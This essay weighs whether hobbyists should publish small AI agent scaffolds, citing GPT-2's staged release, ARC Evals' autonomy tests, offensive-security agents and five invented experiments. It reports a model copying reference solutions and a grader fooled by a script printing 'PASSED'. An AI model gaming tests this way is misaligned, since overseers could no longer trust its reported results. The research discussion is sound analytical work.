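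*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its staged release of GPT-2, explains that the intervals between releases gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said the plan could change if people misused the large version already released, or because of its research partners' findings.

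Several researchers did not wait and reproduced the model in whole or in part, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had also copied the model and would release it in open defiance. He later changed his mind, but for a while the outcome depended on one person's judgement, which is the situation the curse describes.

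By the time of the full release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could build such models on their own. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given others time to prepare. It is hard to tell which without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

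A hobbyist could release an agent in stages too, beginning with a description and adding the score, the code and finally the transcripts. Staging is useful only if the author learns something between stages and others can't easily recreate what is withheld. The sixty-line script probably meets neither condition, because hardly anybody would use it in ways the author could observe, and a programmer could rebuild it from the description in an afternoon. Staging makes more sense for an attack agent, because the owners of vulnerable software can fix it between stages.

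### Whether a publication helps attack or defence

That interval comes from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software maker privately before they publish a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that AI researchers on both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their arguments from that field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

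Disclosing software flaws works well because a fix often takes only weeks and can reach users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this holds for much of AI, because misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, and say that other benefits of openness might still outweigh the harm.

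An author applies the framework by asking what attackers and defenders would each gain from publication. Either group may already have the knowledge or be able to find it, and both need some skill to use it. Defenders also need a solution they can afford and implement everywhere. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Releasing code mostly helps less skilled people, because experts could reconstruct it from the paper.

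An agent that attacks websites resembles the computer security case more than the telephone fraud does, because website owners can repair the weaknesses it finds. But many never do, and publishing an attack does little to protect their sites. The hobbyist's programming script doesn't help attackers or defenders much, and careless users are a more realistic concern than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that authors can often deal with accidents by fixing the technology before they publish it, which for the script means choosing safer default settings.

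The paper also rejects premise 3 as a basis for deciding, along with the argument that the literature already contains most of a finding. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. Lewis and colleagues use a conflicting standard, which counts only what a publication adds to available information.

The two standards give different answers for an attack agent that is only slightly better than existing ones. Publishing one more such agent is nearly harmless, but a policy of publishing every such improvement may not be. The answers differ less for small programming agents. If everyone published scripts like the hobbyist's, the field might gain a few days of progress a year, and many more people would learn how agents fail. An author could reasonably favor or oppose everyone doing so, depending on their view of premise 4.

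### Secret by default

Leahy went on to lead Conjecture, an AI safety company that adopted one of the strictest publication policies in the field. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in 2022, classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only particular groups may know about a private one. Staff should start a new technical project as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable, and the company dismisses anyone who deliberately leaks a secret.

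The policy uses the same arithmetic as the curse. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, there is a 74% chance that they all keep it. That falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. Conjecture therefore shares each secret only with the people who need to know it.

The policy also covers attention hazards. Its examples of hazardous information include the fact that the company uses, or is merely interested in, a published method for training networks faster.

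A private project can become public only if every member agrees and the company gets approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The outside vote is a reasonable remedy for the curse, but requiring unanimity inside the project gives each member a veto. One reader also complained that the policy describes a procedure but leaves the main question, which ideas are hazardous, to those in charge.

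Under this policy, the hobbyist's script would start out secret, since an agent that solves more tasks could conceivably count as capabilities progress. It might well stay secret, because a busy outside expert has little reason to spend time reviewing a gain of four percentage points. This default may suit a company whose staff train and study large models every day, but if it applied to everyone who writes small agents, it would suppress thousands of harmless projects to catch a few that matter.

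### What ARC Evals withheld, and what METR publishes

ARC Evals, now METR, had to make this decision about agents in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four simple agents that attempted twelve tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file to obtaining a student's login details with a fraudulent email. The student had consented, and a supervisor intercepted the emails. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

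The team did not publish the agents' code, although it claimed no major technical contribution in their design. The paper still explains the loop step by step. For example, the program saves long outputs to a file, drops the oldest actions when the history becomes too long, and lets one copy of the model delegate work to another. A competent programmer could build something similar from this description. The team also withheld the complete transcripts and the detailed account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses, which would be harder to reproduce.

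ARC Evals had a concrete reason to worry, because Richards, who created AutoGPT, told the group that a description of its tests in the GPT-4 documentation had inspired him. The group thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, since LangChain's developers had started independently and earlier. But the case shows how little withholding code can achieve, since a short account of a safety test, with no code, was enough to inspire the most famous agent of 2023.

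ARC Evals was unusually explicit in its reasoning about who should decide. Its best guess was that a fuller publication would reduce risk overall and that most of the relevant people would approve. It held back because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns and there had been little public discussion. This gave a worried minority more influence than they would have had in an imagined majority vote, which would have favored publishing. The choice is easier to defend because it was reversible. ARC Evals said it might publish the material later, and in the meantime it offered access to safety researchers and planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers.

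METR has since become more open about scaffolds. In 2024 it described in detail how it had improved GPT-4's scaffold and how well each version performed. The code for Triframe, the scaffold it used to test GPT-5, is also public. By then, capable open-source agents were easy to find, so METR's own code contained much less that was new to readers.

A hobbyist who followed the 2023 practice would publish the description and the score, but withhold the code and transcripts until others had reviewed them. For the sixty-line script, outsiders would then have to wait for the transcripts, which are the part most likely to help them understand how agents fail. The practice is better suited to agents given dangerous tasks, as some of ARC Evals' were.

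### Rules for papers, and tests without agents

Formal rules mostly apply to academic papers. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, universities and charities, recommended that researchers consider possible harms early in a project and that conferences weigh them when reviewing papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gives authors a checklist with questions about negative effects on society and about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Its reviewers can refer a paper to ethics specialists.

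An author who submitted the hobbyist's script to such a conference would probably write a few sentences about misuse, and reviewers would be far more likely to reject the paper for thin evidence than on ethical grounds. Reviewers would look more closely at an attack agent. But most small agents never go through review, because their authors post them on GitHub or a blog. An author can also upload a paper before any reviewer sees it, so a conference cannot prevent a release by rejecting the paper.

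In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of a field replacing separate decisions with a common one. A similar agreement would be much harder to reach for small agent experiments, because the people who run them need no laboratory or funding and share no professional body.

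Some people in AI safety recommend publishing an evaluation but keeping the agent that performs best on it private. Companies can then test their own models, and researchers can work on agents that refuse dangerous actions, without getting a better agent. The recommendation is about the best agents available, so it doesn't cover a script that gains four points over a plain loop. Under this recommendation, the LessWrong poster should clearly have published, since the project was only an evaluation.

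Publishing the test but keeping the agent private has drawbacks, however. Scores can change greatly with the scaffold, so readers can't check or interpret a score without knowing which scaffold produced it. A benchmark may also attract more effort than a scaffold does, as critics of *Numberwang* argued. A reasonable compromise is to publish results for a standard public agent, such as mini-SWE-agent, alongside those for the private one.

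### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for commerce

AI companies keep much of their own work private, often for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. Such a delay might incidentally slow people who would misuse the work, but the most commercially valuable papers are not necessarily the most dangerous.

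One clue to a company's motive for secrecy is whether it restricts an ability or only the knowledge of how to build it. Anthropic, for instance, sold Claude Code widely without publishing its source code, which kept the design from competitors but let customers use everything it made possible. A company worried mainly about what the agent could do would have limited who could use it. ARC Evals had no agent to sell and offered its unpublished material to other researchers, which is the opposite of keeping a commercial secret.

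The two motives can also coincide. Conjecture says its policy covers only information that could advance AI capabilities, not threats to its reputation, but a faster way of training models would be both hazardous and commercially valuable. Anthropic's staff have said that the company weighs the safety benefits of a publication against the risk of acceleration, case by case. Outsiders see only what a company publishes after such a review, so they can't tell how often commercial interests decide the outcome.

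Commercial secrecy can also make AI less safe. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which outsiders need to hold the laboratories to account. Hindering competing researchers for commercial motives is unethical when public health is at stake, according to a commentary on the botulinum case quoted by Lewis and colleagues.

Hobbyists should therefore not treat a laboratory's silence about a technique as evidence that the technique is dangerous, or copy that secrecy as if it were a safety norm. Hobbyists can have mixed motives too. Someone who hopes to turn a script into a product has a good commercial reason to keep the code private, and should give that reason instead of calling the script too dangerous to share.

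## Criteria for publishing, applied to five experiments

Most hobbyists have no company policy to follow and no reviewer to ask, so they need a way to decide for themselves. Seven questions cover most of what the arguments about the four premises turn on:

1. Is any part of the experiment new to the people who could use it?
2. How much does it gain over the best simple public scaffold, at equal cost?
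3. Would the gain outlast the next model?
4. How soon would somebody else find it?
5. Does it serve a particular harmful task?
6. Is it likely to draw money or people?
7. What would publication teach, and could readers learn that without the risky part?

Questions 1 and 7 follow Shevlane and Dafoe, who consider what attackers and defenders already know and compare the effects of releasing ideas, code and easy-to-use tools. Question 2 comes from *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which retested three published programming agents against much simpler strategies. One strategy was to retry whenever the code failed the tests supplied with the problem, with slightly more randomness each time. The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than this strategy, and one of the three cost over 50 times as much. Questions 5 and 6 draw on *Reducing malicious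 use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), which distinguishes software that people can use directly for harm from publicity that gives them the idea.

Question 4 is more controversial, because Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should not justify publishing something by saying that someone else would soon publish it anyway. None of the verdicts below depends on question 4 alone. Question 3, the part of question 6 about money and people, the order of the questions and all the numerical thresholds are a synthesis of the arguments about the four premises, and no published source backs them.

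An author can stop at question 1 if nothing is new to any likely user. Those users include people who cannot program, so an easy-to-install version of a familiar attack still counts as new. The answers to questions 2 to 4 show roughly how large the effect is. Even a small effect can matter if the task is harmful or the audience is large, so a yes to question 5 or 6 outweighs reassuring answers to the earlier questions.

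Question 3 is the hardest to answer in advance. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) expected the next model to replace shallow scaffolding, but not context management or fast ways to check an agent's work. Another said that workarounds for a weak model had become "shackles" on a stronger one. Barbaste and colleagues describe an automatically designed scaffold in which long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, better tools 3.3, and the code between model and tools 2.2. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points. The finished scaffold also helped models from four families. This suggests that improvements to memory will usually stay useful for longer than improvements to prompt wording, though Starace's results for Claude Opus show that a stronger model can gain more from a scaffold than a weaker one.

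### Five invented experiments

The experiments in this table and their results are all invented. In each case the plain loop uses the same model as the experiment.

| Experiment | Result | Plain loop |
|---|---|---|
| Script that adds planning and self-criticism | 370 of 500 programming tasks | 350 |
| Team of five agents that exchange messages, published as a failure | 41 of 100 tasks, for $300 | 55, for $100 |
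| Set of prompts for a hard benchmark | 60 of 100 tasks, for $120 (the best public agent also solves 60, for $1,200) | 48, for $96 |
| Agent that runs machine-learning experiments overnight | Medal-level results on 11 of 20 competition tasks | 10 |
| Agent that searches software for security flaws | 22 of 40 known flaws, plus 6 unknown ones in current programs | 9 known flaws, no unknown ones |

### Planning and self-criticism: publish everything

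Public agents already plan and criticise their own work, so only the exact prompts, the score and the transcripts are new. The script's four-point gain over the plain loop may disappear if both spend the same amount. Given the run-to-run variation estimated earlier, a second run of the plain loop would solve about 65 of the 150 tasks that the first run missed. If a simple test caught a third of those 150 failures and the hobbyist reran only those 50 tasks, the plain loop would solve about 22 more tasks for roughly a tenth more money. That is slightly more than the script gains by making extra calls on all 500 tasks.

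The script's self-criticism step resembles Reflexion, one of the three agents that Kapoor and colleagues retested. Reflexion cost over 50% more than their retry strategy and was no more accurate. The researchers used short problems and older models, and warned that reflection might still help with harder tasks.

The hobbyist should therefore publish the code, prompts, score and transcripts, state the confidence interval, and make the script run commands in a sealed-off copy of the machine by default. The verdict would change if the script raised the score by about 20 points at equal cost, on fresh tasks, with several models including a newly released one. A gain like that would be new to professionals too, and would call for the same care as the cheap prompts below.

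### A failed team of agents: publish, with the transcripts

The team of five agents did worse than the plain loop and cost three times as much. If their results differed on 40 tasks and only the plain loop solved 27 of them, the team's true solve rate is probably between 2 and 26 percentage points lower.

Real experiments have failed in a similar way. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), three agents worked in parallel on machine-learning competition tasks and sent one another messages. Their medal rate was 33.3%, compared with 55.7% for a single agent. Three parallel agents that sent no messages reached 52.4%, so the messages seem to have caused most of the drop.

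Publishing a failed experiment still speeds up other developers a little, because they can avoid repeating it. If 30 of 100,000 agent developers each save two days, the average saving is 52 seconds per developer. But publishing also gives readers a record of how agents mislead one another, which is useful to anyone supervising them.

Publishing failures can also correct expectations about AI progress, such as the assumption that automated searches will soon find every good scaffold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude Fable 5 improve a research agent's scaffold using the logs of earlier runs. The model gave too much weight to a single run and made sweeping changes, none of which seemed to fix the main problems.

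The verdict would be reversed if the agent were easy to repair. If the transcripts showed that one faulty line had been deleting messages, and correcting it raised the score to 80, readers would soon find the fault. The author would then in effect be publishing a strong agent, and should assess it as a success rather than a failure.

### Cheap prompts: results now, prompts after a test

The prompts match the best public agent at a tenth of the cost, but this is a smaller advance than it sounds because the plain loop also costs $2 per solved task. Compared with that loop, the prompts solve 12 more tasks for $24 more. Most scaffolds gain less over a good simple baseline, so this result deserves a closer look.

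The author should first read the transcripts for cheating, because copying an answer takes less work than working it out. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. They also showed that, under the benchmark's original grading, an agent could pass without editing any source code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

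The next step is to try the prompts on a second benchmark. If they contain hints that suit only the first, few people will gain much from them. But the saving could have a more general cause. Vats and Golev link the cost gap between scaffolds to turns in which the agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command. Prompts that prevent such turns might save money on many kinds of task, including harmful ones.

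A general tenfold saving would matter because someone with $1,000 could solve 500 of these tasks instead of 50. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the same saving would otherwise take about a year to arrive. One participant in a forum discussion strongly opposed publishing any algorithmic advance that drastically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability. But other people might quickly find part of the saving themselves. Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to choose worked examples for prompts, which cut running costs by 53% with one model and 41% with another at similar accuracy.

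The author should publish the score, the costs and an outline of the method immediately, but withhold the prompts for a few weeks while testing them. If the saving disappears on the second benchmark, the author can release the prompts too. If it holds for several kinds of task, the author should privately consult two knowledgeable people before releasing the prompts. The author would have no reason to wait if the plain loop, given $120 and sensible settings, also solved 60 tasks.

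### Overnight machine-learning experiments: publish, unless the agent keeps improving

An agent that does AI research could speed up the development of better models, so even a modest gain in AI research would matter more than a similar gain in ordinary programming. But one extra task out of 20 is no evidence of a gain, because scores can vary that much between identical runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the same model solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 in another, with the same scaffold and settings.

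Brilliantov and colleagues give a better reason to expect little gain. They compared a minimal agent with four elaborate open-source systems for machine-learning work, using the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. With every frontier model they tested, the minimal agent did at least as well as the elaborate systems. The largest improvement came from letting the model run code and read the errors, which any plain loop allows. An elaborate system had a higher average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the margins of error overlapped.

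The invented agent therefore probably adds nothing for people with access to a frontier model, though it might help someone who relies on a small free model. Competition tasks also have clear scores, which much AI research lacks, so the agent could be more useful than the benchmark suggests. On balance, the author should publish the code and results, with default limits on spending and internet access.

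Steady improvement without a new model would reverse this verdict. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that an agent which writes its own tools and keeps them for later rounds might keep gaining abilities while its model stays the same. Researchers could test this hypothesis by comparing such an agent with agents that have only fixed tools. It matters because AI companies mostly reassess dangerous abilities after further training, so an agent that improved between assessments would not prompt a new one. If the invented agent solved 11 tasks, then 14, then 17, on fresh sets of 20, the author should keep the code private, repeat the test to rule out luck, and show the results to a testing organisation such as METR.

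### A search for security flaws: report the flaws, hold back the agent

This agent finds more than twice as many known flaws as the plain loop. An expert might build something similar, but publishing the agent would give people who couldn't build one a working tool for finding ways into other people's software.

The first step is to report the six unknown flaws privately to the programs' developers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a long dispute over publishing flaws openly at once to force defenders to act, but private reports are clearly better for these six, which nobody else is known to have found. After a 90-day delay, the flaws are safe to publish, but the agent may not be, because repairing six programs does not protect the thousands of others it could search.

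The author should publish the success rates, costs, a general description, the test built on 40 known flaws and advice for defenders. Software maintainers could get the agent on request. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a more dangerous program. The researchers plan to release their test environment but restrict the worm's source code, settings and experimental data to their team. They also informed the Canadian government of their results.

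Many researchers are less careful. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 39% made their code public, and another 11% printed the attack prompts. Only 7% restricted or withheld the code for stated security reasons, while 43% did not mention whether it was available.

Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make their agents easier to misuse. Happe and Cito want every such paper to consider this, and whoever publishes the invented agent should too, since its count of 22 flaws could rise to 35 with next year's model and no change to the code. Export law may also apply, because an international agreement and an EU regulation both control exports of software for breaking into computers.

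The author could release the agent if a free, easily installed tool already found the same flaws at about the same cost. Attackers would then gain little from the release, and maintainers without a security budget would have another way to check their programs.

### Between full release and silence

Ovadya and Whittlestone classify the choices by what an author releases, when, and to whom. Five of the options suit small agents:

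| Option | What it protects | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Results without code | Keeps a working tool from people who cannot write one | High: others can test the idea but not the exact score |
| Evaluation without the agent | Keeps the agent private while others test their own | Moderate: others can repeat the test but not the agent's result |
| Delay | Gives defenders or the author time to act | None in the end, if the author keeps to the date |
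| Private review | Catches some of the author's misjudgements | None if the reviewers approve a full release |
| Stated disclaimer | Warns careful users | None |

Publishing results without code is a poor compromise for the planning script, because others could easily rebuild the script but could not check the reported score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, also notes that withholding a codebase blocks reproduction. Withholding code does at least attract little attention, because it is common. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observed that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run.

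For the security agent, releasing the evaluation is a better choice. Other researchers can run the 40-flaw test on their own agents and check the author's figure for the plain loop. But they have to take the figure of 22 on trust unless the author lets a few of them run the agent privately.

A delay can end on a fixed date, after periodic reviews, or after an event such as another team publishing the same technique. Waiting for another team makes the author's release almost harmless, but the author loses the credit, and if everyone waits, nobody publishes. A fixed date is better when developers need a known period to repair their software.

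Private review can help with the cheap prompts, since another person may notice a harmful use that the author missed. But reviewers can have their own interests. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that restricted release could become a loophole for suppressing findings that threaten someone's finances or reputation, and could lead people to rebuild systems in secret without proper controls. An author who withholds something on a reviewer's advice should therefore state the reason and set a date to reconsider.

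A disclaimer against making AI more capable cannot stop anyone who wants to do so. A specific warning, such as "this agent deleted files in 3 of 100 runs, so use a sealed-off copy", is more useful, but it is no substitute for making the sealed-off copy the default.

### Lenient authors

Authors want to publish, so they may favour answers that support publishing. Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers they examined recognised the potential for misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. Small biases also compound when the premises behave like factors in a product. An author who underestimates each of four factors by half will estimate a sixteenth of the true harm.

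Asking for facts instead of scores removes some of this freedom. Other people can check whether a public version exists, what the plain loop costs and which models the author tried, especially if the author publishes the answers with the code. Authors also have a reason not to understate their gains, since they usually want to impress readers and can't easily announce a breakthrough while claiming that the agent adds nothing.

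That pressure does not help with question 5, because admitting that an agent would be useful to criminals does not attract readers. If an agent performs a harmful task, the author should have someone else answer that question, preferably someone with no stake in the publication.

### The price of checking

A proper comparison can cost more than the experiment. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 runs on seven benchmarks, or $190 a run. Running an agent and a plain loop three times each would therefore cost about $1,140. Machine-learning agents are much more expensive to test. Brilliantov and colleagues say that evaluating an agent three times on a standard set of 75 tasks takes thousands of hours of processor time. A hobbyist who spent $60 on a script will not, and should not have to, pay such amounts to learn that it is harmless.

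Ethics boards for research on people have a similar problem. As Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, these boards exempt studies with minimal risk, give slightly riskier ones a faster review and examine the rest in full. Authors of small agents could start with four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the task an attack, a fraud or some other harm, or do the transcripts contain working instructions for one?
- Does the agent improve itself from run to run, or do AI research without supervision?
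- Does it appear to beat the best public agent, or to match it for less than a third of the cost?
- Is a large audience likely, for instance because the author has many followers or the agent installs in one step?

An author who answers no to all four can publish after removing any passwords from the transcripts and choosing safe default settings. This takes about ten minutes and no model calls. A thousand hobbyists would spend about 167 hours on it in total, whereas a thousand full comparisons would cost over a million dollars. An author who answers yes to any of the four works through the seven questions before deciding whether to publish.

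The planning script and the failed team pass this check. The other three need a closer look: the cheap prompts because of their low cost, the overnight agent because it does AI research unsupervised, and the security agent because of its task.

The check will miss some cases. An author may not foresee a large audience, as happened with Nakajima and BabyAGI. Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a "slow drip" problem, in which research advances so gradually that no single step looks dangerous, and a "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of work become harmful together. A hobbyist with one script would struggle to notice either problem. Testing organisations are more able to, because they can regularly combine the newest models with the best public scaffolds and measure what the combination can do.
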